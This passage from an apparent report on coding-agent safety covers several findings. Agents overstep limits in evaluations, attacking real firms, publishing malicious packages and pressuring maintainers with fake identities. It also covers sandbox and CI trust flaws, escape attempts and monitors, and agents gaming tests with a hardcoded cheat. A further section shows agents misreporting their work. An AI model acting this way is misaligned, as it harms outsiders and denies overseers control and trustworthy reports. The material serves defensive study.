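| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These rates come from tasks designed to lead agents into causing harm, so they don't show how often agents do damage in everyday work. To build the benchmark, a model repeatedly reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker agent completed one and caused a particular harm. Chen and colleagues then kept the 150 best-rated of 1,046 such cases. Stronger models still caused harm in many of them. People who checked a sample of 25 cases judged four to be flawed, which is too few to account for a harm rate of more than half.

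The most relevant measurement for testing comes from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026), which asked agents to test a function in a real repository.

| Agent and model | Changed the environment needlessly | Changed unrelated files | Deleted files | Wasted resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 1% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 28% | 24% | 1% | 24% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
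| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 46% | 6% | 32% |

Many of these actions would do no harm on a temporary runner. For example, installing an unneeded package or changing system settings counts as a needless change. Deletions were rare, but a 1% rate would still mean ten in a thousand testing tasks. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

OpenHands did worse than smolagents here, although it was the most cautious agent in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and counted different things. An agent that rarely destroys passwords may still install packages nobody asked for, so a single benchmark isn't enough to judge an agent's safety.

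### Tests that use up time, memory or disk

A test can also do damage by using too many resources. Do and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 moved a function to a new file and ran the relevant test. The test passed, but GPT-5 kept running it. Their measure of wasted resources also covers endless loops, huge files and failed commands that an agent repeats without making progress.

A developer's blog post, *How a Single beforeEach Killed Our CI for 36 Hours* (akshaynikhare), shows that one line of setup code can cause damage. The line turned a two-minute test suite into one that never finished, and six CI runs each continued until they hit the six-hour limit. The project had about 1,140 tests and 76 types of database record. If the line acted on each of the 76 tables before every test, each run would require more than 86,000 operations.

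The post doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent could easily write such a line because it would work well in a small project. An agent that works in a loop might also respond to the timeout by restarting the job. If the tests share a database server with the live shop, customers will notice the slowdown too.

### Which defenses would limit the damage?

| Defense | Dropped tables | Real messages and payments | Runaway tests |
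|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable database | Yes, if the test can't reach any other | No | No |
| Separate credentials | Yes | Yes, with test accounts for those services | No |
| Resource limits | No | Only a cap on the number | Yes |
| Preview run | If someone reads it and it is accurate | If someone reads it and it is accurate | Rarely |
| Backups | They restore most of the data | No | No |
| Approval | If the person can see the target | If the person can see the recipients or amount | Rarely |

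Disposable databases and separate credentials work best together. Prisma's shadow database was supposed to be disposable, but the agent could point it at the live database's address and had a password that worked there. The command would have failed if the password had been valid only for a test database. The PocketOS case shows that live credentials must also be kept where the agent can't find them.

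A disposable database can differ from the live one in ways that hide bugs. The shop should use the same database software for both and fill the test copy with invented customers. It should also use test accounts for payment and email services, so that tests can't charge real cards or deliver real messages.

Resource limits are easy to set and reliable. In the 36-hour case, a ten-minute time limit would have cut the waste to one hour and still given the normal suite five times as long as it needed. Limits on memory and disk also protect the runner. These limits don't protect outside services, so a load test also needs a cap on the number of requests it sends and a short list of addresses it may contact.

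A preview run, or dry run, lists the changes a command would make without making them. It is useful before an agent alters a database, and Antipov's article recommends it. But the command that reset the 22 tables was meant only to compare two structures, so people could easily have mistaken it for a harmless preview. The safest preview uses an account without write permission.

Backups limit data loss when other defenses fail, though they can't undo actions such as sending an email. GitHub restored most of its database in 2010, but one very large table slowed the work, and some changes made after the last backup may have been permanently lost. At PocketOS, the same call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. The shop should therefore keep a copy that neither the runner nor the agent can delete, and practice restoring it.

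When an agent asks for approval to run `pytest`, the reviewer can't tell from the request which tables the cleanup step will drop. The check is better placed in the database, which could block the dropping of live tables until a second person sees exactly which tables would be lost and confirms.

Written rules for the agent are a weaker substitute. Do and colleagues found that rules alone reduced the average rate of misbehavior from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands but raised it slightly in smolagents, from 12.8% to 13.0%. Combining selected rules with narrower tools suited to each task reduced the rates to 12.3% in OpenHands and 6.1% in smolagents. Agents in OpenHands could still get around the narrow tools through the command line. On tasks that involved running or testing code, the combination didn't reduce wasted resources.

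### Why a refusal is weak evidence of safety

An agent that refuses a direct request to delete a database may still delete one while testing. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that agents carry out some operations during testing tasks that they refuse when asked directly.

Even without that finding, a refusal would be evidence about only one request. In the cleanup example, the agent has no reason to refuse, because the developer asked for a price check. The deletion happens because of a setting that the request didn't mention. A record of what the machine executed would show a connection to the live database and then the commands that dropped its tables.

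*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an agent by the commands it issued and the state of the system afterward, not by its own account, which can be wrong. When Do and colleagues asked one agent to run a function, it only read the code and described what would happen. The PocketOS agent, asked to explain itself, wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That may be true, but a model can produce a plausible confession even when it doesn't describe the actual cause.

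Records of a run can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues compare files and settings after the agent finishes, so they would miss a permission that the agent loosened and then restored. A sent email may leave no trace in the project's files. Qu and colleagues combine a log of commands, the agent's own record of its tool use, and copies of the files from before and after the run. The shop would also need the logs from its database, email and payment services, stored where the test can't change them.

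## How can test code gain access it was not meant to have?

The cleanup step that dropped the shop's tables involved no privilege escalation, because it used a password that its account already had. Suppose the shop's owner wants generated tests only to read the project's files and report a result. A test could still get the publishing token in three ways.

| Route | How the test gets the token | What went wrong |
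|---|---|---|
| Inherited secret | It reads the token from the runner's environment variables | The job gave the test more than it needed |
| Changed configuration | It edits a script that the publishing job runs later with the token | A job with more rights trusted a file that the test could change |
| Sandbox escape | It uses a flaw in the sandbox to reach the machine outside, where the token is | The sandbox failed |

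A test escalates its privileges when it uses an inherited token to access the live server. Reading the token on the runner barely counts as escalation, because the test's account is already allowed to read it.

A configuration change is easier to overlook because the test never touches the token. Suppose the shop has moved the token to a separate publishing job, which reuses the test job's project folder to save time. If a generated test has added a line to the build script in that folder, the publishing job will run that line with access to the token. An agent could cause this without an attacker, for example by making the build script install an extra package so that a test passes. The shared cache in the Cline incident offered a similar path.

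### What each kind of isolation blocks

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine, with separate files, network connections and process list. If nobody passes the token into the container, the test can't find it there. But a container shares its kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine outside. Programs send the kernel a request, known as a system call, whenever they open a file or send data. Code can escape the container through a flaw in how the kernel handles these requests, or through a careless setting. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

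System-call isolation puts another layer between the test and the shared kernel. For example, gVisor handles most system calls itself, so the test has far less contact with the shared kernel. A virtual machine gives the test its own kernel. Both make an escape harder, but neither stops the test from reading a token that somebody has put inside the sandbox.

Network rules limit which addresses a test can contact. They can stop the test from sending a token to an unapproved address, but it could still print the token in a public log. The rules have to be enforced outside the sandbox, where the test can't change them.

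Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a stolen one won't work the next day. But a test that finds a fresh token can use it immediately. Many CI services issue such tokens to a job on request, and any code in the job may be able to request one. The shop should therefore allow only the publishing job to request them.

This command runs the shop's tests in a fairly strict container:

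```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000 --cap-drop ALL --memory 1g --pids-limit 200 \
  shop-tests pytest
```

The container has no network access, and its files are read-only apart from a temporary folder. The tests run under an ordinary user account without special kernel rights. They can use up to one gigabyte of memory and 200 processes, and Docker deletes the container when they finish. Docker doesn't copy the runner's environment variables into a container by default, so the token stays outside unless someone built it into the `shop-tests` image.

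| Defense | Inherited secret | Changed configuration | Sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Yes, if nobody passes the secret in | Only if no other job reuses its files | In part |
| System-call isolation or virtual machine | No | No | Yes, against most kernel flaws |
| Network rules | They hinder sending it out | No | They limit the damage if they sit outside the sandbox |
| Short-lived credentials | They shorten the time for misuse | No | They shorten the time for misuse |
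| Clean copy for the publishing job | No | Yes | No |

The last row gives the only full defense against the edited build script. The publishing job has to fetch the version of the code that a person approved.

### SandboxEval's 51 checks

Settings like these don't always work as their owner expects, so Rabin and colleagues built SandboxEval to test them. They wrote 51 short Python programs by hand, each based on something hostile code might try, and ran them on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff lets users upload their own analysis code, so it has to treat that code as potentially malicious.

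The installation already had several layers of protection. It ran each piece of untrusted code in its own container, under an ordinary user account and behind gVisor. Its network rules blocked all traffic except to a few internal addresses that the container management software needed. It also limited computing resources and running time and gave the code read-only copies of the data.

| Group | Checks | What they try | Result on Dyff |
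|---|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Read details of the hardware, network, processes, users and environment variables | Seven exposed; sensors, other users and other users' processes denied |
| Folders | 6 | Find and list the working, parent and top-level folders | Exposed |
| File details | 3 | Read owners, permissions and other attributes | Exposed |
| File structure | 7 | Find, create, move, copy, rename, delete and compress files | Changes possible in two folders only |
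| File contents | 6 | List and use files that the code can read, write or execute | Reading in seven system folders, writing in two |
| File privileges | 4 | Change owners and permissions | Denied |
| Outside communication | 8 | Reach websites, other servers, email, text messaging and cloud storage | Denied |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Use up resources, gain administrator rights, corrupt the system or shut it down | Denied |

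Most of what the checks exposed is harmless. A program usually needs to know its time zone and working folder, and the container had a separate view of most of the rest. The exception was the environment variables, which included keys, IP addresses and checksums. Rabin and colleagues don't say whether anyone could have misused the keys, but the finding led them to review which variables the container needed. This is probably the most useful result for the shop, because the platform still exposed keys to the code it ran, even though its maintainers had thought hard about hostile code and blocked network access.

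The code could write only to `/tmp`, which holds temporary files, and `/proc`, which holds information about running processes. The search found 5,901 writable files but only 527 readable ones, which is puzzling because a program can usually read a file that it can write. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main findings, but it makes the counts unsuitable for comparing Dyff with another system.

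On a research laptop without a sandbox, every attempt to communicate with the outside succeeded, as did forcing a restart or shutdown. A developer's laptop is probably no safer. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let agents run with automatic approval, which gives the agents the developers' full permissions.

#### What a denial proves

A "denied" result in the table is often indirect. Rabin and colleagues didn't want to damage a system that might have been badly configured, so they replaced many dangerous actions with safer proxies. For example, they checked whether the account had permission to change a protected file instead of trying to change it. If the network was blocked, they inferred that a flood of web requests would fail too. They acknowledge that the proxies don't guarantee that the real action would fail. The inference from a blocked network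 is fairly safe, but the one from file permissions is weaker because many attacks are meant to get around permissions.

The checks are also much better at finding loose settings than flaws in the sandbox. None of them tries to exploit an unknown weakness in the kernel or gVisor. They also don't track whether another job later uses a file, so they would miss the shop's edited build script. A clean result is good evidence about inherited secrets and open networks, but provides little evidence about the other two routes.

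Even so, checks like these take almost no effort to run. The shop could plant a fake token on the runner and run a short program that searches for it whenever somebody changes the CI configuration.

### The flaws shown at Black Hat

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee demonstrated attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged tested each company's agent against that company's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a careless customer.

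Meged traces the attacks to one kind of mistake, a failed "trust handoff". One part of the product marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that label for a more powerful action than the label was meant to cover.

| Agent | Weakness | Route | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A checker and the program behind it read the same text differently; later, approved reading tools could send secrets out | Inherited secret | Several patches and new security features |
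| Gemini CLI | It trusted the project folder automatically, and its commands could read secrets held by the process that started them | Changed configuration and inherited secret | A new trust model for CI |
| Codex | A second pass with more rights loaded an instruction file that the first pass could change | Changed configuration | Separate, isolated jobs |

#### Claude Code

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's CI tool, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. The tool ran 23 security checks on commands, but the checks accepted one option as harmless text when the program receiving it would use it as the location of another program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged still got secrets out, first through commands for reading data that the tool approved automatically, and then through public download counters on Hugging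 Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), explains that this was possible because Claude Code had approved the whole Hugging Face site in advance, including pages that an attacker controlled. Claude Code therefore did not ask for permission to visit them. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw. The Comment and Control attack had similarly used GitHub, a permitted site where an attacker can receive data.

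Like Meged, Microsoft (2026) found a vulnerability in this tool, reporting in June that the tool could expose CI secrets when an agent processed untrusted GitHub content. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) described a flaw that could have compromised any repository using the tool's workflow, including Anthropic's own. RyotaK also noted that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations involved.

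#### Gemini CLI

In MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), Google states that a flaw in Gemini CLI could let a crafted settings file run code on the host machine before the sandbox started. Because the code ran outside the sandbox, a stronger sandbox would not have stopped it. Google gave the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score on the standard severity scale.

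According to Google's advisory, which Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces, the problem arose because the agent automatically trusted the project folder in CI, where no one is present to answer a question, and loaded settings from it. A stranger's pull request can change that folder's contents. The fix changed how the agent decides whether to trust a folder, and Google warned that it might break some existing CI jobs.

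A better model wouldn't have helped with this kind of flaw. SecurityWeek notes that one of the attacks Novee reported involved neither prompt injection nor a decision by the model. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the Gemini CLI flaw when the record came out in June, so the flaw's score reflects potential rather than actual harm.

#### Codex

OpenAI's workflow ran its agent twice in the same folder, with more permissions on the second pass. An attacker who influenced the first pass could write instructions into the project's AGENTS.md file, and the second pass would then load them as trusted. The attack works like the shop's edited build script, except that the attacker adds instructions for a model instead of a line of code.

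*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the two passes into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. It adds that other organizations with similar multi-pass workflows may still be exposed. Splitting the jobs in OpenAI's own repository doesn't change a customer's CI file.

None of the three cases required escaping a sandbox. For a team with limited time, this suggests checking what each job inherits and which files it trusts before strengthening isolation.

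### When evaluations reached real systems

The most detailed accounts of agents exceeding their intended limits come from model evaluations. In those evaluations, people built the environments to test models, whereas the shop's agent builds its environment to test software. Both pose the same containment problem, because an agent with a goal runs code and may be able to reach more than its operators intended.

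#### The UK test in July 2026

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs with seven models in a comparison of two simulated networks where models practice attacks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organizations, across 10 of the runs. In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

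AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but the sandbox had open access to the internet. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

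Seventeen of the actions came from 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%), and two came from 1 of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares are a poor guide to other settings. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

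#### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic (2026) reports four incidents in evaluations that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. All the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI and used a stolen credential to enter a security company's database |
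| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task |

In the Mythos 5 case, fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked an inherited secret, the credential that opened the database. A test runner that installed the same package and had access to a token could have leaked it in the same way.

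Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A sandbox therefore gives little protection if it depends on the model to identify the boundary.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Of the six incidents, this is the only one that involved breaking through a sandbox. Four involved a network connection left open by mistake, and in the UK test the connection was open on purpose. The companies and AISI chose what to disclose, so this count can't show how common each kind is, but it supports the same conclusion as the Black Hat cases, that ordinary configuration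 deserves attention first.

### How often do models try to break out?

An agent escapes only if it attempts to and the attempt succeeds. The available figures are mostly about attempts.

Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents, including one that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. In that simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the models had no legitimate way to succeed, these rates are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary testing tasks. The models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems, although Mythos 5 also wrote that its environment was simulated during the real incident.

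Training seems to affect these attempts. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, this model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and did so more than the same model before that training and several public models. Another language model imitated the results of every command, so the experiment showed what the trained model would attempt, but not whether a real sandbox would have stopped it.

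The best evidence on whether models can escape sandboxes comes from Anthropic's scan of its recent internal evaluations. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox tools to reach outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system. Anthropic was checking its own tools with automated monitors, which can miss things, and most of the models probably had no reason to try to escape. The result is still mildly reassuring for a team whose sandbox is configured correctly.

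Teams can also test their own setup. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision. If the model fails after many attempts, that is decent evidence that the sandbox holds for that model and configuration. This test would be excessive for the shop, but a company that runs thousands of agents on shared machines has more to lose from an escape and could reasonably repeat it with each new model.

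Monitoring is a useful second layer. Anthropic found that the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth, and that Anthropic's newer live monitors catch such behavior reliably. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. For a test runner, a simple alarm on unexpected network traffic may be more dependable, since it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. AISI, for example, was alerted by network traffic.

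### What strict isolation costs

The usual advice is to apply least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. The principle dates from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying it to agents and also recommends complete mediation, which means checking every access and not only the first. The flaws Meged found are examples of what happens when systems don't follow these principles.

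Least privilege is easy to apply to the discount function, whose tests need no network, no secrets and hardly any files. It is harder to apply to the checkout tests. They need a database, perhaps a payment service, and packages that the agent has to download first, so they would fail under the strict container command.

| What the test needs | Way to provide it | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Download them in an earlier step that has a network but no secrets | An extra step, and hostile packages can still run |
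| A database | Start a disposable one on a closed network with the test | More setup, and possible differences from the live database |
| A payment service | Replay recorded responses | The recordings go out of date |
| A real payment service in test mode | Allow that one address and add the test key outside the sandbox | Someone has to maintain the exception |
| Its own containers | Use a separate virtual machine | Slower and more expensive runs |

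A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key. The test sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds one and forwards the request to the payment service. The test can then use the service but can't read or leak the key. Anthropic likewise requires its partners to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. The proxy doesn't stop a test from misusing the payment service, so the shop still needs a test account there.

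Tests that start their own containers usually get access to the runner's container service, and a program that controls that service can often start a container with full access to the machine. A team could add this access to make one test work without noticing that it has undone most of its isolation.

System-call isolation also has drawbacks. gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, and some software doesn't run under it. The delay is probably tolerable for an ordinary test suite, but a performance test would measure the sandbox's overhead as well as the shop's own performance.

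Isolation can also give an agent an impossible task. Suppose the shop tells its agent to make every test pass but blocks the network that the checkout tests need. AISI and Anthropic both warn that agents given unsolvable tasks tend to look for workarounds. The shop's agent might replace the payment service with a mock, search the disk for a credential or edit the CI file to open the network. The instructions should therefore name the tests that can't run in the sandbox and tell the agent to report them as not run. Anthropic also advises phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false, as it did in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

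Zhang and colleagues point out that people tend to skip or switch off security measures that get in their way too much. A developer whose checkout tests keep failing may remove the network rule for the whole project, which leaves the shop less secure than a rule with one exception would. It seems better to run the many tests that need no outside service in the strict container, and to give the few that do their own job with test credentials. AISI has moved in the same direction since July. It is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and anyone who wants internet access for an evaluation now has to justify it.

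## How can a test run report success when the software is faulty?

Strict isolation keeps the shop's publishing token safe, but it doesn't prevent execution manipulation, which makes a test run's reported result misleading. By contrast, when a fault-enforcing test is written in good faith, the run is reported accurately and only the expected value is wrong.

An outsider can manipulate a test run by changing the files, caches or settings it uses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues. SWE-bench restores the official test files before it grades a submission but leaves other files in place. A submission can therefore include a configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that overwrites the result of every test. It would pass almost every task without fixing anything. A stranger's pull request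 or a poisoned cache like the one in the Cline incident could bring the same kind of file into the shop's project.

An agent can also manipulate a run with no attacker involved, because it needs a pass to finish its task.

| What the agent does | In the shop | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or skips a test | Changes the expected 40 to 30, or marks the test as skipped | No failures |
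| Writes code that recognizes the test | Returns 40 only for the tested price | No failures |
| Ends the run early | Makes the program stop with the code for success before the failing test finishes | A successful job |
| Reports a run that never happened | Writes that all tests pass without running them | A sentence in the summary |

The second method looks like this in the discount function:

```python
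def apply_discount(price, percent):
    """Return the price after taking off the given percentage."""
    if price == 50 and percent == 20:
        return 40
    return price - percent
```

Both of the shop's tests now pass. The agent hasn't edited the test file, and a second run on another machine gives the same result. But the function is still wrong for nearly every price the tests don't check.

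Such code is harder to spot in a large project. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists variants that depend on test file names, expected strings or local paths. It also describes changes to the testing setup that affect which tests run and can look like ordinary compatibility fixes.

### Why training can teach a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an attempt earns a point for passing both discount tests. Code that multiplies the price by `1 - percent / 100` and code that returns 40 for the one tested price both earn the point, so training rewards them equally. If a test contains a mistake, or the task is too hard for the model, only the shortcut earns the point. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring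 instead of doing the task as intended.

Companies can create such flaws by accident. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a small share of its computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password. Attempts that guessed common passwords therefore scored better. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from later training runs.

The habit can extend beyond tests. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained in exploitable environments. The model attacked other systems in simulations and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. It seemed well behaved whenever a situation had no clear grader, so ordinary checks could easily miss the problem.

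Some models seem to learn to exploit loopholes more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen models learned to exploit them very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes, while GPT-OSS models transferred the behaviour to new problems much more easily. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheating in just 1% of the fine-tuning examples made a model prone to severe reward hacking in later reinforcement learning.

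Closing every loophole is technically difficult, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Anthropic therefore also tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. The aim is to keep a model that learns to exploit a scoring flaw from also learning to break rules in general.

### Tests that an honest agent can't pass

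Cheating is hard to count because a passing test looks the same whether the agent solved the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by making the tests contradict the task's written description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description.

In the shop example, one version of the tests might expect 45 instead of 40 while the description stays the same, so a correct function would fail. A second version would keep the test that expects 40 and add one that expects 45 for the same price, so no ordinary function could pass both. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so an agent that passes has not followed the description.

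They built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that neither the original solution nor an empty change could pass. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.

The table gives some of the 2025 results alongside figures for newer models. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's own set of impossible problems, as reported in *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an April 2026 system card. The last two come from Vaid's experiments on the LiveCodeBench tasks.

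| Model | Task | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Real projects, one wrong value | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Real projects, contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Short problems, one wrong value | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Real projects, contradictory tests | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's problems, without and with a warning against cheating | 45.0%; 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's problems, without and with a warning against cheating | 37.5%; 20.0% |
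| GPT-5.6-luna | Short problems, working alone | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Short problems, after seeing a teammate cheat | 0% |

None of these rates measures how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. Some of the apparent cheating may be misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.1 once kept an outdated setting that a wrong test required and said this preserved backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a sincere reading of the task.

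Other cases are clearer. GPT-5 passed one pair of contradictory tests by creating a value that counted as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter so that the same call returned a different answer the second time. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to.

The last two rows are weak evidence that newer models have mostly stopped cheating, because GPT-5 also did well on short problems. The gap between its 2.9% and 76% suggests that a low rate on programming puzzles is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a large project. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It did reason about a grader in most of its long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, although the prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic doesn't think most of this reasoning led to cheating.

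Outside software testing, some newer models cheat more than older ones. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that let an agent cheat on tasks such as protein design and creative writing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and they acted on a larger share of those they found.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent that rarely cheats alone may behave differently after seeing another agent cheat successfully. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each before running it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

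Each agent got a hard LiveCodeBench problem from ImpossibleBench, a private copy of the files, and tools to edit code and run the visible tests, which contained one wrong expected value. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing special cases for them, and told an agent that couldn't finish the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

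When live teams of 4 and 16 agents worked this way, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The next table separates some of the causes. All its figures are for GPT-5.6-luna but come from different experiments.

| What the agent saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
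| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Much of the rise from 7% to 96% therefore came from a single sentence about how the system accepts work, before any teammate had cheated. For GPT-4.1, however, most of the increase came from the example of an accepted cheat. Its rate was 9% with no such example in the record and 86% with one.

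Agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat, and the drop from 96% to 68% supports that explanation. But the record also contains working code for a test that no correct solution can pass, which may be why rejection helped only partly. The AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on the next problem, where the record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% against 32%.

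Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without any acceptance marks, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence that cheating can spread through a network comes from one programming problem.

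A warning from an honest agent worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

#### How close is this to software testing?

The agents wrote solutions to puzzles and didn't write tests, install anything or work in a large project. About 80% of the 20,111 agents were the small model GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4%.

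Model rankings may not hold in other settings either. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That paper supports the basic finding that cheating can pass from one coding agent to another.

The setup does resemble one common situation. Suppose an earlier agent left the test that expects 30, and the shop asks a second agent to correct the discount function. The correct function fails that test, so the second agent faces the same choice as the agents in the experiment. It can also read the project's history. If earlier agents got their changes merged by writing special cases, the second agent can find the method there, along with signs that the project accepts it.

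### False reports about tests

Sometimes the test run works correctly but the agent misreports it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had given developers in real work sessions. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what they supported.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 6% misreported the outcome of a check and 4% misreported whether or when the agent had done something. These shares cover only the claims that users caught, and a user who never repeats a test is unlikely to challenge a false result.

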